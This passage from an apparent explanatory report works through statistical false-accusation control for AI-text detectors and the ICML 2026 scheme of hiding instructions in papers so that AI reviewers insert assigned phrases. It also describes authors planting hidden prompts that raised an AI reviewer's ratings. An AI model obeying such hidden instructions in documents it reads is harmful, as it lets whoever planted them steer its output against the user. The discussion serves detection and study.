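t = 0.01 × (16,000 + 980,000t) / 1,000,000.

The solution is t = 0.00016. The detector then flags about 16,160 documents, about 158 of them human-written, so 0.98% of the flags are false. This matches the formula, since 98% of the batch is human-written and 98% of 1% is 0.98%.

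If only 20 of the million documents are watermarked and the detector still catches 80% of them, the threshold falls by a factor of 1,000, to about 1.6 in 10 million. On average, the list would contain 16 watermarked documents and 0.16 human ones. About 15% of such lists would include at least one human document, and the rest would lead to no false accusations.

The table also includes Benjamini and Yekutieli's stricter version of the procedure, for documents whose scores depend on one another. Power is 80% throughout the table.

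| Procedure and target | Threshold with 20,000 watermarked | Expected human documents flagged | Threshold with 20 watermarked | Expected human documents flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni, FWER 5% | 5.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.05 | 5.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.05 |
| Holm, FWER 5% | 5.1 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.05 | 5.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.05 |
| Benjamini–Hochberg, FDR 1% | 1.6 × 10⁻⁴ | 158 | 1.6 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.16 |
| Benjamini–Yekutieli, FDR 1% | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 11 | 1.1 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.01 |

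The procedures would differ in power. Suppose half the vocabulary is green and the watermarked texts have 220 tokens and a green share of 65%. In the batch with 20,000 watermarked documents, Benjamini–Hochberg would catch about 80% of them, Benjamini–Yekutieli just over half, and Bonferroni about 18%. Compared with Benjamini–Hochberg, Bonferroni would spare about 158 human authors but miss about 12,000 more watermarked texts. In the batch with 20 watermarked documents, Benjamini–Hochberg would catch only about three.

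### Documents whose scores are related

The simple proof of the Benjamini–Hochberg guarantee requires each human document's score to be independent of all the others, which is a strong assumption for texts that share authors, topics and stock phrases. Benjamini and Yekutieli showed that the guarantee also holds under a weaker condition called positive regression dependence. Roughly, this means that learning one human document scored high never makes high scores elsewhere in the batch less likely.

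To state the condition exactly, let X be the list of all the documents' scores. A set D of such lists is increasing if raising any score in a list never takes that list out of D. For example, all the lists in which at least 500 documents score above 4 form an increasing set. Positive regression dependence requires that, for every human document i and every increasing set D, the probability

P(X is in D, given that Xᵢ = x)

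never falls as x rises.

If the scores are jointly normal and the detector flags only high ones, the condition holds when no human document's score is negatively correlated with any other score. The scores of machine-written documents can be correlated with each other in any way. A hidden factor that pushes many scores in the same direction, such as a stock phrase that scores high under the key, usually creates dependence that satisfies the condition. But the guarantee still covers only the average over batches, and a shared factor can concentrate the false flags in a few of them.

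For any other form of dependence, Benjamini and Yekutieli proved that the operator can keep the FDR at q by running the same procedure with q divided by

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m.

This sum comes from the worst case. A human document whose p-value lies between (j − 1)q/m and jq/m can appear only on a list of at least j documents, so it adds at most 1/j to the false share. Its p-value falls in that interval with probability q/m. Adding the expected contributions from all the intervals gives at most q/m times the sum above. If the p-values were independent, the result would be q/m alone.

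The sum grows with the logarithm of the batch size. It is about 14.4 for a million documents and 21.3 for a billion, so an operator who wants an FDR of 1% over a million documents must run the procedure at 0.07%. Benjamini and Yekutieli described the correction as very often unnecessary and too conservative. Even with the correction, the threshold is looser than Bonferroni's at the same target once the procedure flags more than 14 documents out of a million.

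The uncorrected procedure is not always safe when scores are correlated. *The Benjamini–Hochberg Procedure Can Fail to Control the FDR* (Dobriban, 2026) disproved a long-standing conjecture that it is safe for two-sided tests with correlated scores. The watermark experiment in *Sample-Efficient Multiple Testing with Adaptive Data Collection* used e-values, a measure of evidence for which a similar procedure controls the FDR under any dependence.

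### Documents that arrive one at a time

Benjamini–Hochberg needs every p-value before it can flag anything. A platform that checks posts as people submit them has to decide whether to flag each one without knowing the later p-values or how many there will be.

The simplest solution is to split a fixed error budget among the tests. For example, a platform could test the first document at α/2, the second at α/4, the third at α/8 and so on. The levels add up to α, so the FWER stays below α however many documents the platform tests. But the levels shrink quickly. With α at 5%, the twentieth document is tested at about 5 in 100 million, about the same level that Bonferroni would set for each of a million documents. A slower schedule postpones the problem, but the levels still have to approach zero.

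Foster and Stine proposed alpha-investing in 2008, which allows the budget to grow again. *Generalized Alpha Investing* (2013) contrasts it with alpha-spending, where the budget can only fall. The platform starts with a budget W(0) and chooses a level αⱼ for document j that it can afford. After the test, the budget becomes

W(j) = W(j − 1) − αⱼ/(1 − αⱼ) if the platform does not flag the document, and W(j) = W(j − 1) + b₀ if it does,

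where b₀ is a fixed reward. Foster and Stine proved that this controls a modified rate, the expected number of false flags divided by roughly the expected number of flags. Javanmard and Montanari (2016), in *Online Rules for Control of False Discovery Rate and False Discovery Exceedance*, proved control of the FDR itself for a broad class of such rules. They assumed that the p-values of the human documents are independent of all the others, and that an extra flag never leads to a stricter level later. The starting budget and the reward together must not exceed the target.

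With a target of 1%, a platform could start with an error budget of 0.5% and add 0.5% for each flag. Testing a document at one in a million uses about 0.0001%, so the starting budget covers 5,000 documents without a flag. If the platform flags 1.6% of documents, as in the larger example above, it can keep testing at about 8 in 100,000. That is half the Benjamini–Hochberg threshold, because half of the 1% went into the starting budget. If it flags only 16 documents in a million, it can keep testing at just 8 in 100 million. Over a long stream, the online rule therefore adapts to the amount of machine-written text in much the same way as the batch procedure.

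The order in which documents arrive matters, however. *Online control of the false discovery rate with decaying memory* (Ramdas, Yang and colleagues, 2017) describes two problems. In "piggybacking", a run of correct flags can build up a budget that the platform later uses up on many false ones, while the overall share of false flags still looks low. In "alpha-death", a long run of human documents may leave the budget too small to flag anything. The paper proposes a version of the FDR that gives recent decisions more weight than old ones.

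### Why an author's fate depends on strangers

Critics object that an operator who relies on a 1% FDR guarantee accepts in advance that about one in a hundred of the people accused may have written their own work. The number of false accusations also has no upper limit. Even if the procedure works as designed, a hundred batches like the larger example would produce about 15,800 false flags.

A second objection concerns fairness between authors. Benjamini–Hochberg would flag a human-written essay with a p-value of one in 100,000 in the batch with 20,000 watermarked documents, but not in the batch with 20. An innocent author's risk of a false flag is about one in 6,200 in the first batch and one in 6.2 million in the second, only because of what other people submitted. Anyone who flooded a site with watermarked spam would make its honest contributors easier to accuse. Javanmard and Montanari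 note the same feature in online rules, which require less evidence for a flag as the number of flags rises.

Defenders reply that using a fixed threshold also means accepting a quota of false accusations, without stating it. Suppose the operator had fixed the threshold at 1.6 in 10,000 for both batches. In the first, about 1% of the flagged documents would be human-written. In the second, the detector would flag 16 watermarked documents and about 162 human-written ones, so 91% of the flagged documents would be human-written. *Who Wrote This?* (2026) gives a similar example, in which the share of flags that are correct falls from 95% to 16% when AI-generated essays make up 1% of the total instead of half.

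On this view, it is reasonable to treat the same essay differently in the two batches, because a p-value of one in 100,000 is stronger evidence of AI use where AI use is common.

The reply works well against loose thresholds but is much weaker against a threshold of one in a billion, which allows almost no false accusations. The case for batch control then depends on the machine-written texts that such a strict threshold would miss.

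The reply also overlooks that the 1% figure can understate the chance that a particular person on the list is falsely accused. It is an average over all the flagged documents, most of which score far above the cut-off. For the 220-token texts described earlier, the cut-off in the larger batch is about 138 green tokens. A document with exactly that many has roughly a 4% chance of being human-written, so its author might reasonably object to an accusation that relies on the 1% figure.

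### Who decides what counts as a batch

Under FWER control, whether an author is accused also depends on how many other documents are in the batch, because Bonferroni's threshold gets stricter as the batch grows. An operator could loosen it by dividing the documents into smaller batches. A platform that applied Bonferroni at 5% to a million documents a day would have at most a 5% chance of making a false accusation each day, but it should expect about 18 false accusations over a year.

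Benjamini and Yekutieli illustrated the problem with a 1979 study of children exposed to lead, which compared 35 outcomes, divided into three groups. Controlling the FWER at 5% within each group gave six significant findings, while controlling it over all 35 outcomes gave only two. Controlling the FDR at 5% gave nine either way. They explain that controlling the FDR separately in several groups generally controls it across all of them too.

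Testing groups separately reliably controls the FDR over the whole batch only if the groups are large and contain some AI-written essays. Suppose a school runs Benjamini–Hochberg at 1% separately on 1,000 classes in which every student wrote their own essay. About ten classes would produce a flag, and every flag would be false. A university that screens each class separately would therefore get much less protection from the FDR than one that screens all its essays together.

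### Which documents the guarantee covers

An FDR guarantee also depends on which hypothesis the operator treats as null. Liu takes AI authorship as the null, so the procedure returns a list of texts certified as human-written and limits the share of AI texts on that list.

For each document, a language model writes a new version, and the detector computes a signed difference between the original and the rewrite. The difference should be equally likely to be positive or negative if AI wrote the original, and tends to be positive if a human did. The number of documents with differences of −c or lower therefore estimates how many AI texts have differences of c or higher. Liu adds one to this number, divides by the number of documents at c or above, and uses the smallest c for which the result is at most the target.

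Liu tested this on 19 subject areas and four language models, with a target FDR of 20%. One trained score called L2D kept the observed FDR between about 16% and 17% and certified 83% to 94% of the human texts. Another exceeded the target. The guarantee requires exactly symmetric differences, which real rewrites do not produce.

This suits someone collecting human text because it limits contamination, but it does not protect authors against accusation. With the L2D score, 6% to 17% of the human texts did not get a certificate, and with a simpler score based on word probabilities, more than half did not. A teacher who treated every uncertified essay as suspect would accuse all of those authors.

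### When to control which rate

Benjamini and Hochberg thought controlling the FWER matters when one mistake is likely to spoil the overall conclusion. Benjamini and Yekutieli give the example of a clinical experiment that compares several new treatments with one control. If doctors will recommend a treatment based solely on that experiment, the analyst should control the FWER. If the experiment only selects candidates for further research, controlling the FDR is appropriate, and its target can be higher than the usual significance levels because later work will remove the mistakes.

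Screening for AI text divides in the same way. In triage, a flag leads to another check, such as a reader comparing the text with the author's drafts. A false flag takes some of the reader's time and may lead to an awkward conversation with the author, so the operator can choose a higher target FDR. For the 220-token texts, raising the target from 1% to 10% would increase the share of watermarked texts caught from about 80% to about 95%, but it would also increase the number of human documents sent to readers from 158 to roughly 2,000. This is reasonable only if the readers can clear an innocent author and are willing to overrule the detector's flags.

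When the flag itself leads to a penalty, no later stage removes the mistakes, and correctly flagging other authors does not offset the harm. It is then better to control the FWER, over the largest set of documents that the operator will act on. But a Bonferroni threshold, which controls the FWER, would let about 82% of the watermarked 220-token texts in the example go unpunished.

An operator can control both rates on the same batch, using Benjamini–Hochberg to choose which documents people read and Holm's procedure to decide which could support a formal charge. The threshold for controlling the FWER is also less strict in smaller batches. For 10,000 documents, Bonferroni at 5% requires a p-value below 5 in a million, which a strong watermark can reach in a few hundred words. *Detecting LLM-Generated Peer Reviews* (2025) gives conference organisers a method that limits the FWER over all the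 reviews they check.

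## How a 2026 conference bounded the chance of even one false accusation

The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) used FWER control in 2026. Its organisers checked about 53,000 peer reviews for banned AI use and rejected 497 papers because an author had broken the ban while reviewing. They put the chance of wrongly flagging any of the reviews they checked at one in 10,000.

The method comes from *Detecting LLM-Generated Peer Reviews*, which Vishisht Rao, Aounon Kumar, Himabindu Lakkaraju and Nihar Shah published in 2025. Shah was also ICML's scientific integrity chair.

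### A random phrase for each paper

Conference organisers have an advantage over teachers and editors, because they supply the document that the reviewer has to read. Before sending out a paper, they draw a phrase at random from a long list, W, and add an instruction to the file for any AI that reads the paper to use the phrase in its review. Human readers normally don't see this instruction. If a reviewer gives the file to an AI and submits the answer, the review will usually contain the phrase. The organisers flag any review that contains the phrase assigned to its paper.

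Rao and colleagues tried three kinds of phrase. The first was an opening such as "This paper explores the key aspect", built from short lists of words that allow 1,200 combinations. The second was one of 1,000 rare technical terms. The third was an invented citation, such as "Kunz et al. (2018)", which combined one of 9,999 surnames with one of 11 years, giving 109,989 possibilities.

They preferred a random phrase to a typical feature of AI prose because a test for such a feature could repeatedly flag the same reviewer for their writing habits. The phrase is drawn without the reviewer's knowledge, so those habits can't depend on it.

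If a human-written review happens to contain n of the |W| phrases on the list, the chance that one of them is the assigned phrase is n/|W|, because each phrase was equally likely to be assigned. A long review full of technical terms has a large n and therefore a higher risk of a false flag. To limit this risk, the test never flags a review that contains more than k phrases from the list, where k is a chosen limit. The chance of falsely flagging any one human-written review is therefore at most k/|W|.

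The bound holds whatever the reviewer's style. Like the green-list test, this test has a known null distribution, but it doesn't require the words of the review to be independent. If the phrase has to come at the very start, a review can contain only one such phrase, so the bound is 1/|W|. For the invented citations, that is about one in 110,000.

### Why Bonferroni and Holm would flag nobody

One in 110,000 is not strict enough for a large conference that uses Bonferroni. With 10,000 reviews and a target FWER of 5%, each review may have a false positive rate of at most 5 in a million. Setting k/|W| equal to that rate gives

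k = 0.05 × 109,989 / 10,000 = 0.55.

A review that contains its assigned phrase contains at least one phrase from the list, so no review can be flagged if the limit is below 1. The smallest possible p-value is 1/109,989, or 9.1 in a million, which is above Bonferroni's threshold. Holm's procedure starts from the same threshold and loosens it only after the first flag, so it flags nothing either. Neither procedure could flag a review unless the list contained at least 200,000 phrases.

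### One error budget for the whole batch

The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error equally among all reviews. If most human reviews contain no phrase from the list, most of the permitted error is wasted, because the test could never falsely flag those reviews. Rao and colleagues instead count the phrases first and divide the permitted error based on the counts.

Let n₁, n₂ and so on be the number of listed phrases in each review, and let N be their total over the batch. If humans wrote all the reviews, Boole's inequality gives

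FWER ≤ n₁/|W| + n₂/|W| + … = N/|W|.

If N is at most α|W|, the organisers can flag every review that contains its assigned phrase and still keep the FWER at or below α. With 109,989 citations on the list and α at 5%, the limit is 5,499 listed citations across the whole batch. The 10,000 reviews that the organisers could not test with Bonferroni would meet this limit even if half of them contained one listed citation each.

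If N is too large, the procedure discards reviews or phrases until N is small enough. At each step, a program finds the review with the most listed phrases and the phrase that occurs in the most reviews. It drops one of the two after comparing how many occurrences each would remove with how much testing would be lost. The organisers cannot flag a dropped review. Dropping a phrase affects only the reviews to which they assigned it, which is 0.09 reviews on average with 10,000 reviews and 109,989 phrases.

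The program has to do all this without data on which phrase belongs to which paper. Otherwise, it could keep the reviews that matched and drop others to make room, and the phrases assigned to the remaining reviews would no longer be random draws.

The budget also limits how many AI-written reviews the organisers can catch. Every flagged review contains at least one phrase that counts towards N, so the procedure can flag at most α|W| reviews. With 1,200 openings and α at 5%, it could flag at most 60, even if thousands of reviewers had used AI.

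### Tests on reviews from two earlier conferences

As a control, Rao and colleagues took real reviews of papers with no planted phrase. They used 10,022 reviews from the 2021 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), written before ChatGPT existed, and 28,028 from ICLR 2024. They added 100 AI-written reviews that contained their assigned phrases to each set.

The technical terms turned out to be a poor choice. Over 99% of the reviews contained at least one of the 1,000 "rare" terms, and the average 2021 review contained 4.6. Without any correction, about 46 of the 2021 reviews would match their assigned term by chance. The test for single reviews stayed within its limits. With k at 50, which limits the false positive rate to 5%, the observed rate was about 0.5%. With k at 1, which limits it to 0.1%, the test flagged no reviews at all, including the AI-written ones.

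The next table gives the results of the batch procedure. The third column is the ceiling α|W|, rounded down.

| Type of phrase | Target FWER | Most reviews it could flag | AI-written reviews caught, ICLR 2021 | AI-written reviews caught, ICLR 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented citation | 1% | 1,099 | 100 of 100 | 100 of 100 |
| Invented citation | 0.1% | 109 | 92 of 100 | 92 of 100 |
| Opening words | 5% | 60 | 44 of 100 | 24 of 100 |
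| Opening words | 1% | 12 | 6 of 100 | 4 of 100 |
| Technical term | 5% | 50 | 4 of 100 | 1 of 100 |
| Technical term | 1% | 10 | 0 of 100 | 0 of 100 |

The procedure flagged no human review in any of these tests. For the citations, this is weak evidence for the bound, because the 2021 reviews together contained only about 320 listed citations and the chance of even one false match was about 0.3% before any correction. Confidence in the bound has to come from the proof. The experiments are more useful for assessing power, which depends heavily on having a long list of phrases that human reviewers seldom write.

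### The reviews that ICML flagged

ICML 2026 had two policies on reviewers' use of AI. One banned AI from every stage of reviewing, and the other let reviewers use it to understand papers and polish their own text. The organisers placed reviewers under the ban only if they had chosen it or had said either policy would suit them.

*On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) describes how the conference enforced the ban. The organisers built a dictionary of 170,000 phrases and drew two for each paper. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026), a study of the same conference, treats a review containing both phrases as strong evidence that the reviewer had shared the paper with an AI.

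Assigning a second phrase to each paper greatly reduces the expected number of chance matches. Suppose a typical human review contains eight phrases from the dictionary. With one assigned phrase per paper, the organisers should expect 53,000 × 8/170,000, or about 2.5, chance matches over the whole batch. With two, there are 170,000 × 169,999/2, or about 14.4 billion, possible pairs. Eight phrases form 28 pairs, so the expected number of matches falls to 53,000 × 28/14.4 billion, or about 0.0001.

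That is also the FWER that Agarwal and colleagues give, though their post does not show the calculation. Spread over 53,000 reviews, it comes to about two in a billion per review, close to the rates that watermark designers aim for. With so many pairs, even the Bonferroni correction would have worked. At a target of 1%, it would let the organisers flag any matching review containing up to 74 dictionary phrases. Chance matches among human reviews of the same paper are not independent, because those reviews share the paper's two phrases, but the Bonferroni bound still holds.

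The test flagged 795 reviews by 506 reviewers, about 1.5% of the reviews under the ban. A person inspected every flagged case. ICML deleted the reviews and removed 51 reviewers from the pool because more than half of their reviews had been flagged.

The heaviest penalty fell on 398 "reciprocal" reviewers, who had to review because they had submitted papers. ICML rejected their 497 papers, about 2% of all submissions. It had warned that it could reject every paper by a reviewer who failed in their duties. Co-authors therefore lost papers over reviews they had not written, which makes a false flag at such a conference unusually harmful.

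Coincidence can explain at most a negligible part of these results. A detector with a 1% false positive rate would have flagged about 500 human-written reviews in a batch of this size.

Kim and colleagues report that the same test flagged about 2.9% of roughly 34,000 reviews under the permissive policy. ICML took no action on the flagged reviews. A reviewer who was allowed to use AI for some tasks might have produced a match without breaking any rule.

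### Errors that the figure does not cover

The 0.0001 figure is the probability that both phrases appear in a human-written review by coincidence. The proof assumes that the reviewer's words do not depend on which phrases the organisers drew. A reviewer who notices the hidden instruction and quotes it, perhaps to complain about it, violates that assumption. The organisers inspected the flagged reviews partly to catch such cases. A quotation in a complaint should be easy to recognise, but no formula gives the checkers' error rate, and Agarwal and colleagues do not report how many flags the checkers overturned.

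Permitted software is harder to rule out. ICML's *LLM Policy* made an exception to the ban for inadvertent use of AI in tools "not traditionally LLM-based", such as web search and spelling or grammar checkers. A grammar checker that processes only the review has no access to the planted phrases. A search tool that opens the paper might include them in a summary, and a reviewer who copied from that summary could submit both phrases without realising that an AI had written them. This is probably rare, since both phrases would have to end up in the review, but the random draw doesn't limit how often it happens.

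A reviewer could also have been mistaken about which policy applied. In an anonymous survey two months after the review period, 124 of the 1,281 reviewers who answered the question were unsure which policy they had been under. Some had probably forgotten, as Kim and colleagues suggest, since the conference's website displayed the policy on every paper assigned to a reviewer during the review period. A flag on a confused reviewer would be statistically correct, but the penalty could still be unfair.

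The organisers wrote that a flag shows only that the reviewer used an AI at some point while composing the review, and is not a judgement of the review's quality or the reviewer's intentions. They also thanked the reviewers who had written to admit the violation. Those admissions suggest that at least some of the flags were right, though the post gives no count of them.

The test missed a lot of AI use. In trials shortly before the submission deadline, most leading models followed the planted instruction more than 80% of the time, but an AI can follow it only if it has read the file. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledged that the method might catch only the most careless cases, in which a reviewer pastes an AI's answer straight into the form.

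In the survey, 165 of 732 reviewers under the ban (22.5%) said they had used AI anyway. The survey excluded reviewers the conference had caught. The gap between 22.5% and 1.5% shows that most of those who broke the rule went unpunished. It does not measure the test's power, because the survey also counted people who used AI only to understand a paper or polish their own sentences, which may not leave a phrase in the review.

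### The dispute over hidden prompts

The Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), another large machine learning conference, also planted hidden instructions in 2026. Some of its reviewers criticized them in The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference's use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026). Sören Auer, a computer scientist at Leibniz University Hannover, objected that a trap that presumes bad faith damages the trust reviewing depends on. Sara Atito, an AI researcher at the University of Surrey, called hidden prompts a "poor mechanism" that would not solve the larger problems of peer review. She thinks reviewers get too much of the blame because they are the most visible point of failure.

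Shah replied that the approach is workable, and that researchers had given ICML's version "overwhelming support" because they were tired of colleagues who made no effort and pasted in AI-written reviews. Kim and colleagues report that several respondents to the later survey praised the method but considered it "already obsolete", since both reviewers and newer models could get around it. Many wanted conferences to hold reviewers responsible for the quality of the reviews they sign and stop policing the tools they use.

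Auer himself made a kind of false accusation that no FWER for reviewers would include. He found hidden text in the first paper he was reviewing, assumed that its authors had put it there, and initially rejected the paper. He withdrew the objection after finding hidden text in a second paper and seeing other researchers discuss it online. He warned that other reviewers might be rejecting papers for the same reason. The NeurIPS committee told The Transmitter that it was replying to every reviewer who reported a hidden prompt and asking them not to penalise the paper.

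His suspicion was reasonable, because some authors do plant instructions to win favourable reviews. When Rao and colleagues tested such an instruction on 50 papers, an AI reviewer's average rating rose from 7.0 to 8.2 out of 10. ICML's 2025 statement, quoted by Willison (2025), calls the practice scientific misconduct but describes hidden prompts meant to detect AI reviewing as acceptable. *LLM Usage and Manipulation in Peer Review* (2025), an essay on the American Philosophical Association's blog, suggests that detection prompts might be the most ethical defence against AI reviews. However, a reviewer who finds a prompt may be unable to tell who planted it.

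Organisers could prevent that confusion by announcing the prompts in advance, but this would somewhat reduce the test's power. ICML's method was public for almost the whole review period and still produced 795 flags. Its FWER depended only on the reviewers not knowing the phrases, so the method itself did not have to be secret. NeurIPS chose secrecy, and its committee said that discussing the prompts in detail would make them less effective.

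Outsiders therefore cannot check whether the same guarantee applies. One of the NeurIPS phrases that The Transmitter quotes is "The claims of the paper", which many human reviewers might write unprompted. Atito said she had found the same prompt in all four papers she reviewed. If the organisers used a few fixed phrases for every paper instead of drawing them at random, the bound of k/|W| does not apply. A reviewer who habitually used those phrases could then match on every paper, which the random draw was meant to prevent.

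## The case for calibrated detectors that need no watermark

ICML could plant phrases because it supplied the papers its reviewers read. NeurIPS could not do this when it wanted to know how many authors in one of its 2026 tracks had let an AI write their submissions. A watermark test would not have helped much either, because few outsiders can check text for the big companies' watermarks and many open models add no watermark at all. Most editors, teachers and website owners have the same problem.

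Defenders of trained detectors argue that people screening text don't need a watermark. They can calibrate a strict threshold on documents known to be written by humans, usually because they are older than ChatGPT. If new human documents resemble the old ones, almost none will score above the threshold. Because this reasoning involves only human writing, a new language model may cause the detector to miss more AI text, but it doesn't change how human documents score.

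Such detectors already have a mass audience. CJR (2026) reported that the newsletter platform Substack was partnering with Pangram, which sells a trained detector, to let readers scan posts for AI writing.

### Setting a threshold from human documents

If a detector's threshold is set so that exactly 100 of 10,000 human documents score above it, its true false positive rate is about as likely to be above 1% as below, because the sample may contain slightly more or fewer high-scoring documents than human writing in general. *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)* (Tong, Feng and Li, 2016) simulated this with 1,000 data sets and a 5% target, and found that only about half of the thresholds had a true false positive rate below 5%.

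Their solution, Neyman–Pearson classification, introduces a second number, δ, which the operator chooses in advance. It is the probability that the threshold's actual false positive rate exceeds α. The operator trains the classifier on one set of documents, uses it to score n other human-written documents, and sorts those scores from lowest to highest. The threshold is one of the sorted scores, and the k-th of them is called the k-th order statistic.

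To find the right k, let c be the score that exactly a share α of all human documents exceed. A threshold has a false positive rate above α only if it is lower than c. The k-th score is lower than c only if at least k of the n calibration documents score below c, and each of them does so with probability 1 − α. The chance of a bad threshold is therefore at most

v(k) = Σ C(n, j) (1 − α)ʲ αⁿ⁻ʲ, summed from j = k to n.

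The operator uses the smallest k for which v(k) is at most δ. With 10,000 documents, α = 1% and δ = 5%, this allows 83 documents to score above the threshold instead of 100. The stricter threshold lowers the risk of false accusations but slightly reduces the detector's power.

The guarantee holds for any classifier. A poor one catches little AI text but flags no more human authors than a good one. *Neyman-Pearson classification* (2018) points out that the method requires no minimum number of training documents. The calibration documents must be separate from the training documents and drawn independently from the same population as the human documents the operator will later screen. Matching that population is the hardest condition to meet, because people's writing differs between groups and changes over time.

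### How many human documents a low error rate requires

The strictest threshold that a calibration set can provide is its highest score, which corresponds to k = n. The sum then has only one term, (1 − α)ⁿ, the chance that none of the n documents scores above c. Requiring this to be at most δ gives

n ≥ log δ / log(1 − α).

If δ is 5%, the smallest usable calibration set is roughly 3/α documents.

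| Target α | Smallest calibration set, δ = 5% |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |
| 1 in a million | about 3 million |

A detector calibrated on only the minimum of 2,995 human documents catches less AI text than the permitted false positive rate of 0.1% would allow. Its threshold is the highest human score, which gives an average false positive rate of one in 2,996, about a third of the permitted rate. A single unusual document can also raise the threshold so high that the detector misses most AI text.

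A large publisher can support false positive rates down to about 0.01%. For *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, Nakajima and Mizuno (2026) gathered 34,925 abstracts published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) between 2009 and 2018. They kept 30,925 of these out of training, slightly more than a rate of 0.01% requires. A school with 300 old essays can only just support a rate of 1%. Nobody is likely to assemble the 600 million documents needed to justify a rate of five in a billion.

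### P-values with a floor

The procedures for controlling errors over a batch need a p-value for each document, not just a threshold. A calibration set can supply one through a method called conformal prediction. Janga and Zhan (2026), in *How Short Is Too Short*, give the formula for a new document with score s:

p = (1 + number of calibration documents that score s or more) / (n + 1).

For example, if 4 of 999 calibration documents score at least as high as the new one, its p-value is 5/1,000, or 0.5%. The proof assumes only that a new document written by a human is exchangeable with the n calibration documents, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. Its rank among the n + 1 scores is then equally likely to be any number from 1 to n + 1. A p-value of α or less requires a rank in the top α(n + 1), and the chance of that is at most α.

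This guarantee is an average over all the calibration sets the operator might have drawn. In simulations with a target of 1%, Janga and Zhan found that thresholds from sets of 100 documents had an average false positive rate of 0.93%, but the middle 95% of rates ranged from 0.02% to 3.71%. With 2,000 documents, that range narrowed to 0.64% to 1.37%. An operator with a small set could therefore be flagging nearly four times as many human authors as intended without knowing it. Neyman–Pearson classification limits the chance of drawing a set whose threshold exceeds the target false positive rate to at most δ.

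A conformal p-value cannot be smaller than 1/(n + 1), where n is the number of calibration documents, because the count in the formula cannot fall below zero. With fewer than 99 calibration documents, no text can get a p-value as low as 1%. A document that barely outscores every calibration document gets the same p-value as one that outscores them all by a huge margin.

A small calibration set, like a short list of planted phrases, can stop the Bonferroni correction from flagging anything. With n calibration documents, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1). This must be at most α/m, so the calibration set needs at least m/α − 1 documents. At α = 5%, a batch of 10,000 requires 199,999 human documents, and a batch of a million requires about 20 million.

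The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure can still flag texts despite the floor on p-values if the batch contains enough AI text. Suppose an operator has 9,999 calibration documents and screens a million texts at a false discovery rate of 1%. The smallest possible p-value is one in 10,000, and the procedure flags texts with that p-value only if there are at least 10,000 of them. If 16,000 AI-written texts outscore the whole calibration set, the procedure flags them all, along with about 98 human ones. If the batch contains only 20 AI-written texts, the procedure flags nothing, however high those 20 score.

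An operator could try to get p-values below the floor by fitting a smooth curve to the calibration scores and using its tail. Janga and Zhan fitted a normal curve to the scores of Binoculars, a detector that compares how predictable a text is to two language models. The curve's 5% threshold flagged only 1.1% to 3.2% of human passages. That error reduced false accusations, but with a different score it could increase them, and at a threshold of one in a million there would be no calibration documents to reveal it.

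### Error rates in independent tests

*All About False Positives in AI Detectors*, published by Pangram, gives the company's own false positive rate as about one in 10,000, with some variation. SiliconANGLE reported a company figure of 0.0041%, or about one in 24,000, for the newer Pangram 4 model. GPTZero, a competitor, claims 0.08%, according to *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026).

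Nakajima and Mizuno tested Pangram 3.3.2 on 5,000 of the PNAS abstracts. It labelled 4,999 as fully human-written and one as fully AI-generated, a rate of 0.02%. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.0005% to 0.11%, so the result is consistent with the company's figure of one in 10,000, but also with a rate ten times as high.

*AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) draws on 7,462 applications to an American master's programme in public policy, each with at least five essays. The applications came from three admissions cycles before ChatGPT and three after. The last of the earlier cycles closed one day after ChatGPT's release, so nearly every AI flag in those three cycles must be false. In each of these cycles, Pangram 3.1 labelled at most 0.1% of essays as AI, and GPTZero labelled between 0.1% and 0.3% as AI with high confidence.

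Both detectors also have a "mixed" label for text that combines human and AI writing. When Isley and colleagues counted this label as a flag too, Pangram's false positive rate rose to between 1.4% and 2.8% of essays. The rate per applicant was higher because each applicant had several essays that could be flagged. In the last cycle before ChatGPT could have had any effect, Pangram would have flagged 11.9% of applicants for at least one essay. An admissions office that acted on "mixed" labels would therefore have an error rate far above the advertised one. When Pangram announced version 3.0, it claimed near-zero false positives only for the fully AI-generated label.

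Two other tests were smaller. *Synthetic Sources* (2026) ran Pangram and GPTZero on 200 human texts from a public benchmark, and neither detector flagged any. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), a research brief from BFI at the University of Chicago, describes how Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas compared four detectors on 1,992 passages from six genres, including news, novels and résumés. Pangram had essentially no false positives on medium and long passages, while an older open-source detector based on the RoBERTa model flagged 30% to 78% of human text. When Jabarian and Imas capped the false positive rate at 0.5%, only Pangram still caught AI text effectively.

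| Test | Human texts | Detector and label | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nakajima and Mizuno | 5,000 abstracts | Pangram 3.3.2, any AI label | 0.02% (at most 0.11%) |
| Isley and colleagues | Essays from 2020 to 2022 | Pangram 3.1, "AI" | 0.0% to 0.1% |
| Isley and colleagues | The same essays | Pangram 3.1, "AI" or "mixed" | 1.4% to 2.8% |
| Isley and colleagues | The same essays | GPTZero 3.9, "AI", high confidence | 0.1% to 0.3% |
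| Isley and colleagues | The same essays | GPTZero 3.9, "AI" or "mixed", any confidence | 1.0% to 1.6% |
| *Synthetic Sources* | 200 benchmark texts | Pangram and GPTZero | 0% (at most 1.5%) |

These results support the claim that the best commercial detectors wrongly flag about one human text in a thousand or fewer, if the operator acts only on the strictest label. They cannot confirm a rate of one in 24,000, because that would require testing about 73,000 human documents without a false flag.

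One reason to trust the admissions essays more than the abstracts is that they are private, so Pangram is much less likely to have trained on them. SiliconANGLE reported that Pangram trained its classifier on human text from before 2021. The abstracts were public by then, so the training data may have included some of them. Nakajima and Mizuno had no access to that data and could not check.

### Low false positive rates and missed AI text

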